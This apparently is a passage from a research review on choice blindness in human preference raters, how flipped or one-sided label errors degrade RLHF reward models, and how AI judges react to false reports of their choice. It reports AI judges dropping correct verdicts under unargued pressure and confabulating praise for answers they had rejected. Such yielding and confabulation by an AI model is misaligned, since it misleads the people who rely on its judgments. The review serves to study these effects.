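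Exposure may explain more of the effect than the researchers allow. In the second experiment, consistency fell by about 22 percentage points with swaps and by 10 without deception. The false belief would account for the other 12 points, but the margin of error is about 20 points, even if every choice was independent. The researchers found a significant difference between 61.6% consistency with swaps and 78.3% without deception, but that comparison ignores the two groups' different starting points.

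In the first experiment, participants also rated both faces right after explaining their choice, always starting with the one presented as chosen. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) points out that this order could have affected the ratings. The second experiment had no ratings, so the rating order can't explain the drop there.

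Taya and colleagues avoided the problem by asking for ratings in a separate task, about six minutes after the choices. Their 32 participants in Singapore chose between 20 pairs of faces on a computer and typed explanations for ten choices, five of which the program had swapped. The researchers measured how much higher people rated the face they had originally chosen than the one they had rejected, in standard deviations of each person's ratings. These are the results for the 25 people who also completed a second rating about 16 days later:

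| After the choice | Rating gap after six minutes | Rating gap after 16 days |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Explained the real choice | 0.91 | 0.58 |
| Explained the swapped choice | 0.38 | 0.55 |

The swaps weakened people's preferences but didn't reverse them on average, and the effect had disappeared by the second rating. Explaining a real choice strengthened preferences, but participants also saw the chosen face again while explaining their choice, so the explanation may not be the cause. If rating AI answers works the same way, asking for a written reason could make a rater's preference look stronger than it was when they chose.

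### A statistical trap

Many older studies of how choices affect preferences have a flaw that can make preferences appear to change when they haven't. Participants usually rate a set of items, choose between two they rated equally, and then rate everything again. Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, explain why the chosen item tends to score higher the second time even if nobody's preferences have changed.

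Suppose someone's real liking for two songs is 6.8 and 7.3 out of 10, but their ratings vary a little from one occasion to the next and both songs get a 7. They will probably choose the second song because they like it slightly more, and it will probably score higher when they rate the songs again for the same reason. A researcher could easily mistake the new gap in ratings for a change in liking, even though the person liked the second song more before choosing it. Keith Chen and Jane Risen, who identified this flaw, showed that the same pattern appeared when people gave both sets of ratings before choosing.

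Izuma and Murayama report an average effect of 0.26 standard deviations in four studies that dealt with the problem, compared with 0.61 in an earlier review. So choices do seem to change preferences, but by much less than psychologists had thought.

Swap experiments avoid this problem if they compare swapped choices with unswapped ones, because the experimenter decides at random which choices to swap. Both face studies make this comparison. But comparing people who noticed a swap with people who didn't introduces a similar problem, since people with firmer preferences are probably more likely to notice and would have been more consistent anyway. This weakens the 44% figure for undetected swaps but not the drop from 93.3% to 56.6%.

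### Political opinions a week later

*False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018) provides the best evidence for a lasting effect. In two experiments at Lund University in Sweden, participants marked on a tablet how far they agreed with 12 political proposals. The software moved two of their answers to the opposite side of the scale, and the experimenter then went over four answers with them, including those two. All participants had to read out each position, and half also had to explain it. They could change any answer, and they corrected about half of the altered ones. They answered the same questions on paper a few minutes later and again after about a week.

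The researchers report how many answers had crossed the midpoint of the scale, separately for alterations that people accepted and ones they corrected. Combining these figures gives a comparison that doesn't depend on who noticed:

| Answers now on the opposite side from the original | Minutes later: altered | Minutes later: unaltered | A week later: altered | A week later: unaltered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
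| First experiment (140 people) | 43% | 11% | 26% | 12% |
| Second experiment (232 people) | 36% | 13% | 27% | 17% |

So after a week, the alterations had reversed an extra 10 to 14 answers in every 100. That is a substantial effect for real political issues, although most of the initial change had faded.

Arguing for a false answer may strengthen the false preference, but the results from Strandberg and colleagues are weak evidence for this. They also conclude that arguing makes the change in preference much larger. Among people who accepted an alteration, those who had to explain it moved about 10 points further on the 100-point scale in the first follow-up. But people who had to explain their answers also corrected about 10 percentage points more of the alterations, so those who still accepted them may have had weaker opinions to begin with. Across all altered answers, explaining added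 only about 3 points, and the difference was not statistically significant in either experiment. The time people spent talking also didn't predict how far they moved towards the answers they accepted.

### From particular answers to general opinions

A rater seldom sees the same pair twice, so a false record would affect many labels only if it also changed the rater's choices on new pairs, for example by making the rater favour longer answers in general. The face experiments and the Lund experiments mostly retested the same items, so they can't show whether this happens.

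*How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong* (Hall, Strandberg and colleagues, 2013) reports a test for a broader effect, run shortly before the 2010 Swedish election. People said how they intended to vote and answered 12 questions on which the left-wing and right-wing coalitions disagreed. For 113 of them, the experimenter secretly changed an average of 6.8 answers, discussed about four of these with the participant, and then added up the answers with them. 92% accepted a total that put them on the opposite side. Their voting intentions then moved an average of 15.9 points towards that side on a 100-point scale, compared with 1.7 points in a control group of 47 people whose answers the experimenter did not change.

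The researchers' main figure is that 48% were willing to consider switching coalition, but this includes 12% who were undecided both before and after. Only 10% switched from one side to the other, and another 19% went from supporting a coalition to being undecided. The researchers didn't check whether these changes lasted.

Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017) tried something similar before Argentina's 2015 presidential election and found no such effect. In *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, magicians posing as researchers altered the answers of 56 people in Buenos Aires. Participants missed 60% of the altered answers they discussed, but nobody who initially supported a candidate switched. If 10% of people had been willing to switch, as in Sweden, the chance of finding none among 56 would be about 0.3%.

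In a larger online version, a program altered two of each person's answers and then displayed a message that a complex algorithm had found their views closer to the other candidate's. Of these people, 5% changed their voting intention, compared with 3.9% of a control group. The difference could easily be due to chance.

Strandberg and colleagues also found no broader effect when they altered people's answers to make their views of Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump look more moderate. In the street experiment, 94% of participants justified their supposed open-mindedness, yet they still rated the two candidates' competence 53 points apart, compared with 48 points in the control group. The online version showed no significant change in which candidate people favoured overall, but this was a weaker test because, if the false answers had made everyone more moderate, Clinton's and Trump's supporters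 would have moved in opposite directions and partly cancelled each other out in the average.

Strong loyalties may explain some of these null results. Participants in Argentina often said they felt too strongly to vote for the other party, and about half of the Swedes who weren't influenced mentioned their ideology or how they had voted before. Few raters are likely to feel that strongly about bullet points or answer length, so their preferences could be easier to shift. But raters might also treat each pair as a separate task and infer nothing about their own preferences from it.

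### Where this could happen in data collection

In a conversational interface like Anthropic's early one, a fault could make the conversation continue from the rejected reply. The rater would have to read that reply to respond, so they would have a good chance of noticing the mistake. But a rater who missed it might spend several minutes treating the reply as their own choice. All later comparisons would also be about a conversation the rater hadn't chosen.

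If raters confirm an error on a review page, it may influence their later choices in a similar way. *Preference Change through Choice* (Johansson, Hall and Chater, 2011) describes an experiment in which people chose between hypothetical gambles, such as a certain loss of £50 or a 45% chance of losing £100. The researchers then showed them their choices, some of them reversed, and asked them to confirm or reject each one. Few people noticed the reversals, and later choices between the same gambles shifted toward the reversed ones. The chapter gives no figures for this, so the size of the effect is unclear.

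The risk is clearer when a developer repeats pairs to check raters' consistency. In the first face experiment, people later chose the face they had originally rejected in 43% of swapped pairs. If a tool shows a rater the wrong choice and later repeats the pair, the rater may agree with the false label, and the check will appear to confirm it. The tool shouldn't show raters their recorded choice until they have judged the pair again.

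A summary screen might show a rater that they preferred the longer answer in 14 of the last 20 comparisons. The Swedish election study is the closest parallel to this, since participants helped add up answers they believed were their own. The online Argentine study, where people received a verdict from an algorithm, is closer to feedback such as "You prefer detailed answers". A total that raters can check might be more persuasive than an unexplained verdict, but the two studies differed in too many other ways to be sure.

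Raters who are applying a developer's own standard, which Coyne calls the extension model, need feedback when they get it wrong, and their later choices should change in response. But if the developer wants to learn what raters themselves value, even accurate feedback could be a problem, because it might make them more consistent with their earlier choices than they would otherwise be.

Carry-over can also happen without a software fault. Johansson and colleagues note that someone who prefers A might happen to choose B, then come to prefer B because they chose it. In a labelling session, a wrong click or the order of the answers could have the same effect.

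Even a weak influence could add up. If a fault reversed 100 labels, and each reversal changed one of the rater's next 20 choices on average, another 100 labels would change. Changes in opposite directions would partly cancel out in training, but if the fault mainly affected one kind of answer, most of the changes would go in the same direction.

### Testing carry-over in raters

None of these experiments measured whether a false record changes later choices in people rating AI-written text. Wu's participants saw several swaps in one session, but the results cover only what they noticed and wrote.

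A direct test could use pairs of replies with the same content, one written as a list and the other as prose. Researchers would randomly assign each rater to a list group or a prose group. On ten early pairs, spread among ordinary ones, a page would show the reply in the group's format as the rater's choice, whichever reply they had picked, so some of these records would be false. Everyone would then judge 20 new pairs without seeing any record of their choices. If the list group chose more lists than the prose group, the records must have influenced them, because the groups were assigned at random.

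Two more groups would see the same replies, correctly labelled as chosen or rejected, for the same length of time. This would separate the effect of a false belief from the effect of exposure. In every group, half the raters would write reasons and half would only confirm that they had read the page. The analysis would have to include raters who objected to a swap, because leaving them out would again mean comparing people with firmer preferences to people with weaker ones. A second session a week later would show whether any effect lasted.

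The researchers would need about 1,560 choices from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference if one group chose lists 50% of the time and the other 55%. That is 78 raters per group judging 20 new pairs each, and in practice more, because choices by the same person tend to be alike.

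## What wrong labels do to a reward model

A reversed label harms an AI system only if it changes what the reward model learns. Wu's 91% non-detection rate covers only swaps that the experimenter made, so it is not an estimate of how many labels are wrong. If a software fault reversed 1% of a project's labels and raters reported 9% of those errors, 0.91% of the labels would stay wrong. The harm would depend mostly on whether the errors were random or followed a pattern.

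### Random flips

Suppose raters prefer answer A to answer B with probability $p$, and every label then has the same chance $e$ of flipping, whatever the answers contain. A label can name A because the rater chose A and the label survived, or because the rater chose B and the label flipped. The probability $q$ that the label names A is therefore

$$q = (1-e)p + e(1-p) = (1-2e)p + e$$

Subtracting one half from each side gives

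$$q - \tfrac{1}{2} = (1-2e)\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

Randomly flipping labels shrinks every preference's distance from an even split by the same factor. As long as fewer than half the labels flip, the answer people prefer still gets most of the labels. If half flip, the labels contain no information about which answer people prefer, and if more than half flip, the other answer gets most of the labels.

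If $p$ is 0.9 and $e$ is 0.163, then $q$ is 0.77. The gap between the two scores, which equals the log-odds, falls from 2.20 to 1.21. A reward model trained on unlimited labels would still rank A above B, but the gap would be little more than half as large.

A smaller gap can matter later in training. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the reward when the answering model drifts too far from its starting point. If the rewards shrink while the penalty stays the same, the model will learn less from the rewards. Developers can fix that by rescaling the scores, but the lost information is harder to replace.

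### The cost in extra labels

Fisher information measures how much a label reveals about the gap between two scores. Four times as much information halves the margin of error. For one label it is

$$I = \frac{(1-2e)^2\,p^2(1-p)^2}{q(1-q)}$$

When two answers are close, $p$ and $q$ are both near one half, and flips leave a share $(1-2e)^2$ of the original information. Dividing 1 by that share gives the number of labels needed to match one clean label:

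| Labels flipped | Score gap left, close pairs | Information left per label | Labels needed to replace one clean label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 64% | 1.6 |
| 16.3% | 67% | 45% | 2.2 |
| 25% | 50% | 25% | 4.0 |
| 32.6% | 35% | 12% | 8.3 |
| 40% | 20% | 4% | 25.0 |

Wrong labels therefore remove information faster than they shrink the gap. For close pairs, flipping 25% of the labels halves the gap but removes three quarters of the information about its size. For the clearer pair in the earlier example, 55% of the gap remains but only 23% of the information.

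In *Provably Robust DPO*, Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) derive the same factor for direct preference optimization (DPO), the best-known method of training on pairs of answers without a reward model. They prove an upper bound on the error of their version of DPO. The bound is proportional to $1/(1-2e)$ and shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, so keeping it constant takes $1/(1-2e)^2$ times as many labels.

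### Wu's corruption experiments

Wu trained reward models on the 160,800 training pairs in HH-RLHF after flipping 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the labels at random, then tested them on 8,552 unaltered pairs. At each flip rate, Wu trained five copies of DeBERTa-v3-base, a language model with 86 million parameters, and three of Gemma-2-2B, which has 2 billion.

According to a curve fitted to the results, the average reward margin halved at 16.3% flips for DeBERTa and 32.6% for Gemma. Wu concludes that between a sixth and a third of labels must be wrong before the reward signal halves, and suggests that larger models may be more robust. However, under the formula, a reward model that matched the label probabilities exactly would lose half its margin by 25% flips at the latest, and sooner on clear pairs (at about 19% when $p$ is 0.9), so Gemma's figure is too high to come from the labels alone.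 Gemma may not have fully fitted even the clean labels in its single pass through the data, and the estimate also falls in the wide gap between the 30% and 50% conditions. At 32.6% flips, each label on a close pair holds about an eighth of its original information, so the slower decline in Gemma's margin doesn't mean that the labels were still good.

Accuracy, the share of test pairs on which the reward model agrees with the label, fell by only 0.9 percentage points when 10% of labels were flipped, 2.5 at 20% and 4.5 at 30%. At 50% it fell by 17.4 points, and DeBERTa did no better than chance. Wu treats the early stability as a failure of the usual test to reveal damage, but the formula also predicts it, because random flips shrink the gaps without changing which answer scores higher.

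With limited data and 10% of labels flipped, DeBERTa ranked 11.3% of the test pairs differently from the model trained on clean labels. Accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, so about 6.1% of pairs must have gone from right to wrong and 5.2% from wrong to right. Some of these changes would probably occur between any two training runs. A developer would struggle to spot the 0.9-point drop, since accuracy on 8,552 pairs has a margin of error of about one point. Wu could reliably detect 10% flips by comparing several corrupted models with several clean ones, but a developer with a faulty dataset has no clean models to compare.

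The models also relied more on length. The correlation between an answer's length and its score rose from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.22 at 10% and 20% flips and 0.29 at 30%. Wu also reports 0.39 at 50%, but that figure is a rank correlation. On the measure used for the other figures, the correlation at 50% was 0.15, because the scores had bunched together near zero. Labels contain no information about the raters' choices when half are flipped, so the preference for length that the rank correlation shows must have come from the language model or the training process.

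HH-RLHF already contained errors before Wu flipped any labels. Wu estimates that 10–15% of the original labels were wrong, based on the 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its crowd workers. If researchers and workers were equally reliable, the error rate would be nearer 25% by the agreement formula used earlier. Some of the added flips correct existing errors, so flipping 16.3% of the labels in a dataset that was already 12.5% wrong would leave 24.7% wrong, not the 28.8% you'd get by adding the two rates.

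### Choosing the best of several answers

Wu used a best-of-N test to see whether reward models damaged by wrong labels lead to worse answers. A language model wrote 64 answers to each of 200 prompts. Each reward model then selected the answer it scored highest, first from one answer alone, then from 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and all 64. A "gold" scorer rated the selected answers. With clean labels, selection raised the gold score by 0.335 over that of an unselected answer. The gain shrank as the flip rate increased and was effectively zero at 50%.

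The gold scorer was the reward model trained on the original labels of the same dataset, so the test measures how far each corrupted model's picks depart from the clean model's. The clean model would score well even if people disliked the answers it picked, because the scorer has the same preference for length and learned from the same mistaken labels. Wu also notes that every corrupted model's own scores kept rising as it chose from more answers, giving an illusion of improvement. That would happen with any scorer, even a random one, because adding answers can't lower the highest score.

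A separate experiment used a judge that had not learned from the same labels. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, had reward models pick the best of 20 answers, and asked GPT-5 to compare each pick with the answering model's default output. The table gives the share of comparisons that the pick won:

| Model and dataset | No added flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
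|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, HH-RLHF conversations | 80.0% | 78.3% | 69.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, summaries of Reddit posts | 79.4% | 76.4% | 69.1% |
| Qwen-3-1.7B, HH-RLHF conversations | 63.4% | 55.5% | 43.9% |
| Qwen-3-1.7B, summaries of Reddit posts | 81.3% | 76.2% | 63.3% |

These results support Wu's general finding, though the judge was an AI. Llama's performance fell little when 20% of the labels were flipped, and in three of the four cases the reward model was still clearly useful at 40%. But with Qwen on conversations, the chosen answer lost more often than it won when 40% were flipped. The number of errors a project can tolerate evidently depends on the model and the data.

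### Larger reward models

According to Wu, commercial reward models are typically larger than the ones in these experiments, with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters or more. But a larger model won't necessarily tolerate wrong labels. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) tested reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters on four datasets and concluded that performance holds up until 30–40% of labels are flipped, though its results varied by model. With 30% of the HH-RLHF labels flipped, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model kept only 78.9% of its best accuracy, while models with 350 million and about 1 billion parameters kept 88.6% and 90.1%. The chat version of the same Llama model kept 92.7%, so earlier training may matter more than size.

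Some newer methods appear to work even when 50% of the labels are flipped. *PaTaRM* (2025) found that an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model fell to chance at that level, while its own method, in which a language model generates its judgments, lost much less accuracy. If the flips were random, the labels contained no information about which answers people preferred. The remaining accuracy probably came from the language model's earlier training. That training is useful on a public benchmark, but it wouldn't help a developer learn something new about what a particular group values.

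Larger datasets can make up for some kinds of noise. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) trained models of several sizes on 300,000 comparisons with labels drawn from the Bradley-Terry model, so that 33.6% of the labels differed from the noiseless choice. The models followed much the same trend as with noiseless labels. The researchers suspect that more comparisons are needed for the noise to average out. These errors were mostly on close pairs, as the Bradley-Terry model predicts, so they do less harm than flipping a third of all labels at random.

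### Errors with a pattern

More data can't correct an error that always favours the same kind of answer. Suppose a layout fault records the longer answer in 20% of cases where the rater chose the shorter one, and never makes the opposite mistake. If short and long answers win equally often overall, the fault reverses 10% of all labels. Compare it with a fault that flips 10% at random:

| Raters who prefer the shorter answer | Labels for it after 10% random flips | Labels for it after the one-sided fault |
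|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 40% |
| 60% | 58% | 48% |
| 70% | 66% | 56% |
| 90% | 82% | 72% |

The one-sided fault turns a true majority for the shorter answer into a minority whenever that majority is below 62.5%, as it is at 60%. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the statistical survey, treats reward modelling as a regression on the differences between two answers' features. In that regression, length itself would now increase the reward. Between two equally good answers, the longer would win 60% of the labels, which corresponds to a reward about 0.41 points higher. Reinforcement learning would then teach the answering model to write longer answers.

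*Learning Where It Matters* (2026) tested the opposite bias by flipping labels to favour shorter answers. At flip rates of 20% and above, a method designed for noisy labels did worse than ordinary DPO.

Patterned errors can also spread beyond the subject in which they occur. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, Puri and Prakash (2026) further trained 8-billion-parameter reward models on 1,000 pairs of medical or financial advice, always labelling the harmful answer as better. The original Llama-based model never preferred the harmful answer on the test pairs. After training on the medical pairs, it did so in 86.0% of cases across seven other subjects, including law and home safety. When it was trained on the financial pairs instead, the figure was 97.3%. Its overall score on RewardBench 2, a standard test, fell by only about 5 points in each case, from 83.8 to 78.5 and 79.0.

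This was an extreme case, because every label in the extra training was wrong. A thousand reversed labels scattered through a large dataset would compete with many correct ones. But a developer does similar extra training when fine-tuning a public reward model on a small, specialised dataset, and a fault in that dataset's export script could reverse every label. The developer might not see much cause for alarm in the model's score on the usual benchmark.

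The same experiment gives another reason not to judge damage by the reward margin. A control model was trained on 1,000 pairs of sound medical answers, with the more polite answer in each pair labelled as better. Its average margin between sound and harmful advice fell by 92%, from 37.1 to 3.0, but it still scored the sound advice higher 90.5% of the time.

### Are errors on close pairs worse?

Raters seem least likely to report a swap when they are unsure of their choice, so the errors they miss on review are probably concentrated in close pairs. Wu argues that this makes choice blindness especially damaging. In a further test, Wu ranked the training pairs by reward margin and flipped either the 30% with the highest margins or the 30% with the lowest. Flipping the high-margin pairs did little harm to the reward model, while flipping the low-margin pairs made it nearly useless. DeBERTa changed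 its ranking on 23% of test pairs after the high-margin flips and 40% after the low-margin flips.

This result is hard to reconcile with the arithmetic, because if raters are split evenly on a pair, flipping its label replaces one random label with another. Wu doesn't specify which model supplied the margins, or whether "lowest" means closest to zero or most negative, but the result is surprising either way.

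Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF and averaged their margins (the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's) for each pair. A reward model trained only on pairs with averages near zero did about as well as guessing, so it learned little from those labels. About 25% of all pairs had negative averages, meaning the models tended to score the rejected answer higher. When the researchers reversed the labels on the lowest 20% and retrained on those pairs, accuracy improved. *RLTHF* (2025) also reversed the labels that a reward model scored negatively, 25% of those in HH-RLHF and 20% in a summarisation dataset, and obtained models that gave better answers. Wu's test is weak evidence that errors on close pairs do the most harm until someone repeats it with the ranking clearly specified.

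Reversing every label that conflicts with a reward model's prediction isn't a safe way to clean a dataset either. If people prefer one answer by 75% to 25%, a quarter of the labels will reflect a real preference for the other. Reversing those labels may improve a benchmark score, but it removes the minority's view from the data. Under Coyne's authority model, this would amount to changing people's votes.

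### Correcting for flips during training

If a developer knows how often labels flip, they can adjust the training loss. Let $L_{\text{stated}}$ be the ordinary loss for the label in the file, and $L_{\text{reversed}}$ the loss if the label named the other answer. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues use

$$L_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{(1-e)\,L_{\text{stated}} - e\,L_{\text{reversed}}}{1-2e}$$

With 10% flips, this is 1.125 times the stated loss minus 0.125 times the reversed one. Suppose the correct label would give a loss of $L$ and the wrong one $L'$. The file has the correct label 90% of the time and the wrong one 10% of the time, so the average corrected loss is

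$$0.9(1.125L - 0.125L') + 0.1(1.125L' - 0.125L) = L$$

On average, training therefore proceeds as if no label had flipped. The correction removes the bias but can't restore the lost information, so the developer still needs more labels.

It also assumes that every label has the same known chance of flipping, regardless of what the answers contain. In real projects that chance is rarely known, and Ray Chowdhury and colleagues chose it by trying several values. If the errors follow a pattern, the correction can make the estimate less accurate. In the layout example, 60% of raters preferred the shorter answer, but only 48% of labels recorded it as preferred. Correcting for 10% random flips changes the 48% to 47.5%, slightly further from the truth.

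Wang and colleagues found that, with added noise, this loss hardly changed the average win rate of Llama-3.2-3B, which was 75.7% against 75.5% for ordinary training. With no added flips, it raised the win rate of one 8-billion-parameter model from 54.3% to 63.9% and lowered that of another from 68.9% to 63.6%. Their own loss did better on both, reaching 64.6% and 72.5%. It largely ignores labels that strongly contradict the model's current ranking, and they prove that overestimating the flip rate does no harm. But the proof assumes that each pair has one answer that everybody would prefer without noise. Where opinion is really split 70 to 30, assuming a 30% flip rate would push the reward model towards certainty.

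Other methods try to estimate a separate flip rate for each pair. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) predicts this rate from features such as length, and in tests with artificial flips this worked better than assuming a uniform rate. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) still describes noise that varies between pairs as an open problem. It is difficult partly because a fault that favours longer answers can produce the same labels as a real preference for them. To distinguish the two, a developer needs evidence from outside the file, such as the original click log or a set of trusted labels.

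### Two errors that people found late

Large labelling errors have gone unnoticed in practice even without choice blindness, as the following two cases show. UltraFeedback is a public dataset in which a language model scored answers and wrote critiques of them. In November 2023, the data company Argilla sorted its examples by the score of the chosen answer and saw that some top-rated answers were poor. Argilla then displayed the critiques as well, which confirmed the problem, because some answers with the maximum score of 10 had very negative critiques. *Curate UltraFeedack dataset's overall_score* (2023), a bug report that the user dvsrepo posted on GitHub, traced the fault to answers that had received the lowest score. Argilla soon narrowed the problem to about 2,000 examples.

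By then, developers had already used the dataset to train a popular chatbot, Zephyr. Argilla trained a rival, Notus, with the same method, but chose the preferred answers by averaging four ratings instead of using the faulty overall score. This changed the preferred answer in about half of the examples. Most of that change must have come from the new scoring method, since the known faults affected only about 2,000 examples, although Wu attributes all of it to the bug. The two chatbots performed almost equally well. Zephyr scored 7.34 and Notus 7.30 on one benchmark, and their win rates on another were 90.6% and 91.4%. Benchmark scores alone would probably not have exposed the bug. Argilla found it by reading the data, where written critiques contradicted the faulty scores.

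*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early OpenAI paper on training language models from human feedback, describes a bug that made the program use correct labels backwards. A change to the code reversed the sign of the reward, so training favoured the text people liked least. Reversing the reward alone would usually have produced gibberish, but the bug also reversed the sign of the penalty for drifting from the original model, so the text stayed fluent. The instructions told raters to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model learned to write only that, even when the prompt was innocent.

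The researchers were asleep while the model trained and discovered the problem only when training had finished. They suggested letting any rater stop training, just as workers at Toyota can pull a cord to halt a production line. Drops in label quality also often went undetected until after training, because the system fed new labels into the reward model almost immediately. By the time the team identified a poor rater, the reward model might already have learned from that person's labels. The researchers recommended collecting labels in batches instead and checking each batch before using it.

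## Whether AI judges avoid the problem

If raters often let a wrong label pass, a developer could have language models compare the answers instead. But an AI judge might also accept a false report of its own choice, and order and wording might affect which answer it chooses.

### Telling a judge that it chose the other answer

Wu ran a version of the swap experiment on 15 language models from eight companies, using 200 pairs of replies from HH-RLHF. Each model first picked the better reply and explained why. It then received one of three messages:

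- False report: the message calmly congratulated the model on preferring the reply it had rejected, and asked it to elaborate.
- Pressure: the message got the model's choice right, but said that the other reply was much better and that the model should reconsider.
- Control: the message used the same friendly wording as the false report, but named the right reply.

Nine models accepted the false report in at most 1.5% of trials, and the other six did so in 4.1% to 33%. Wu's human raters had let 91% of swaps pass. When a model accepted the false report, it could contradict its earlier reasoning. In one case, DeepSeek-V3 had called reply A "unhelpful and repetitive" and chosen B for steering the conversation towards a solution. When told that it had preferred A, it praised A as focused and clear, and criticised B for an unnecessary tangent.

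Pressure worked far better than a false report. The median model gave up its choice in 91.4% of trials, although the pressure message contained no argument. That figure covers only 13 models because a coding error sent DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B a message that combined pressure with a false report.

Wu also ran a version in which the models first stated their choice without giving reasons. DeepSeek-R1 then accepted 51.7% of false reports, up from 1.5%. Acceptance rose significantly in four models and fell in one, while six almost always objected in both versions. Wu concludes that some models catch a false report by comparing it with their earlier text, not by monitoring themselves.

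### What the test measures

In Wu's test, the text sent to the language model (its context) included its own first answer, so the model could check the report by rereading that answer. The human raters had to rely on memory. A closer human equivalent would leave the rater's original choice and reasons on the screen.

Even without the reasons, the context contained the letter of the reply the model had picked, so DeepSeek-R1 had the information it needed to object. Its jump to 51.7% can't come from losing track of its choice. The jump may have occurred because a model with no reasons in its context more readily treats the user's statement as a correction. The test therefore measures how a model uses its context and how easily it complies, as well as any self-monitoring.

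According to Wu, models accepted more false reports when their first preference was weak. But Wu counted a preference as weak whenever it disagreed with the dataset's human label, and a model can be confident in a choice that a crowd worker rejected. In those trials, the false report named the reply the crowd worker preferred, so accepting it may sometimes have improved the model's choice.

*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) separated the effect of a model seeing its earlier answer from the effect of disagreement. The researchers mainly tested Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, on questions about the latitudes of cities. The model chose between two answers, received advice that supposedly came from another model, and chose again. The researchers sometimes left its first answer visible in the context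 and sometimes replaced it with "xx".

The model changed its answer 13.1% of the time when it could see its first answer and 32.5% when it couldn't. When the researchers attributed the first answer to a different model, seeing it no longer reduced changes, which occurred 33.2% of the time when the answer was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden. So the model stuck to an answer presented as its own, rather than to any answer in the context.

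It also gave too much weight to disagreement. When its first answer was hidden, opposing advice shifted its confidence about 2.6 times as far as the adviser's stated accuracy justified, while supporting advice shifted it by about the right amount. GPT-4o showed both tendencies. Together they could explain why Wu's models mostly rejected a false report but gave in to pressure. However, results from questions with a correct answer may not apply to judgments of quality.

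An answer planted as the model's own influences it somewhat, but the model doesn't always keep that answer. In another test, researchers asked Gemma which of two numbers was even, then replaced its correct first answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed the planted answer in 74.5% of cases, averaged over the different kinds of advice, so it kept an obvious mistake about a quarter of the time. Developers who want a judge to double-check a verdict should therefore leave the first verdict out of the second request.

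### Tests on newer models

The newest model Wu tested, Claude Haiku 4.5, dates from October 2025, and several others are from 2024. Nobody appears to have repeated the test on the judges available in late 2026, but related experiments suggest that newer models still have a limited ability to recognise words they didn't choose. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.5, when asked, recognised 9% to 35% of inserted answers that went against its preferences, with no false alarms.

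Cetoli (2026), in *Sleight of Word Benchmark*, replaced every "the" with an unrelated word in replies as 19 openly available models were writing them. Depending on the model, between 1% and 46% of replies remarked that a word was out of place, but fewer than 0.1% stated that a word had been switched. Some models invented an innocent cause, including one that apologised for writing "Rowboat" and said it had meant to say "That's all!" This looks much like human confabulation, although the substitutions continued throughout each reply and made most replies incoherent.

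There is some evidence that language models can monitor their own internal states. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) inserted the word "bread" into a reply by Claude Opus 4.1 where it made no sense, and the model called it an accident. But when Lindsey also added the internal pattern for "bread" to the model's processing before that point, the model accepted the word as intended. The visible text was the same both times, so the model's answer must have depended partly on its earlier internal state. Lindsey describes this ability as highly unreliable.

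An AI judge's explanation is no better a guide to what caused its choice than a person's is. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) reports that once a choice was in a model's context, the model's later explanations followed that choice. An explanation that fits the choice therefore doesn't show that the stated reason produced it.

Social pressure seems to be less of a problem. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, told judges that 60% to 90% of people preferred the worse answer. Five language models from 2026 changed only 1 to 6 more verdicts per 100 than when the researchers simply repeated the question. Claude Sonnet 5.5 explained that "Popularity is not a measure of accuracy". But these judges saw the claim before giving a verdict and had instructions to be impartial. They might still give way to a user who disagrees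 afterwards.

### When the answers change places

Most pipelines collect an AI judge's verdict once and store it, so nobody misreports the judge's choice or disputes it. The order of the responses matters more, because every comparison presents them in some order.

Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *PRIMEAPE*, had 12 AI judges compare 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages, then swapped the order of the answers and asked again. On average, the judges kept their verdict in 64.8% of comparisons. They chose whichever answer was shown first both times in 15.0%, and whichever was shown second in 4.2%. In the remaining 16%, they called a tie in one order but not the other. The share of verdicts kept ranged from 31.1% for Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, to 87.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.

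All 12 of those judges date from 2025 or earlier. Lukassen and colleagues found much smaller order effects in newer ones. They also sent each question twice in the same order to see how often a verdict changed by chance:

| Judge | Verdicts kept when the order is swapped | Verdicts kept when the question is repeated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 59% | 96% |
| GPT-4o | 74% | 95% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 85% | 91% |
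| Qwen3.8-27B | 85% | 91% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 93% | 96% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 95% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 96% | 97% |

The gap between the columns roughly measures the order effect. It is at most 6 points for the five newest judges, compared with 21 for GPT-4o. The judges couldn't declare a tie, which may have made their verdicts look steadier than those in *PRIMEAPE*.

Cheaper judges can bring the problem back. Lukassen and colleagues also tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each permitted answer without writing text. These models cost about a thirty-seventh as much as the 2026 language models, and most almost never changed a verdict when asked the same question again. But all eight showed an order effect, keeping only 76% to 92% of their verdicts when the order was swapped.

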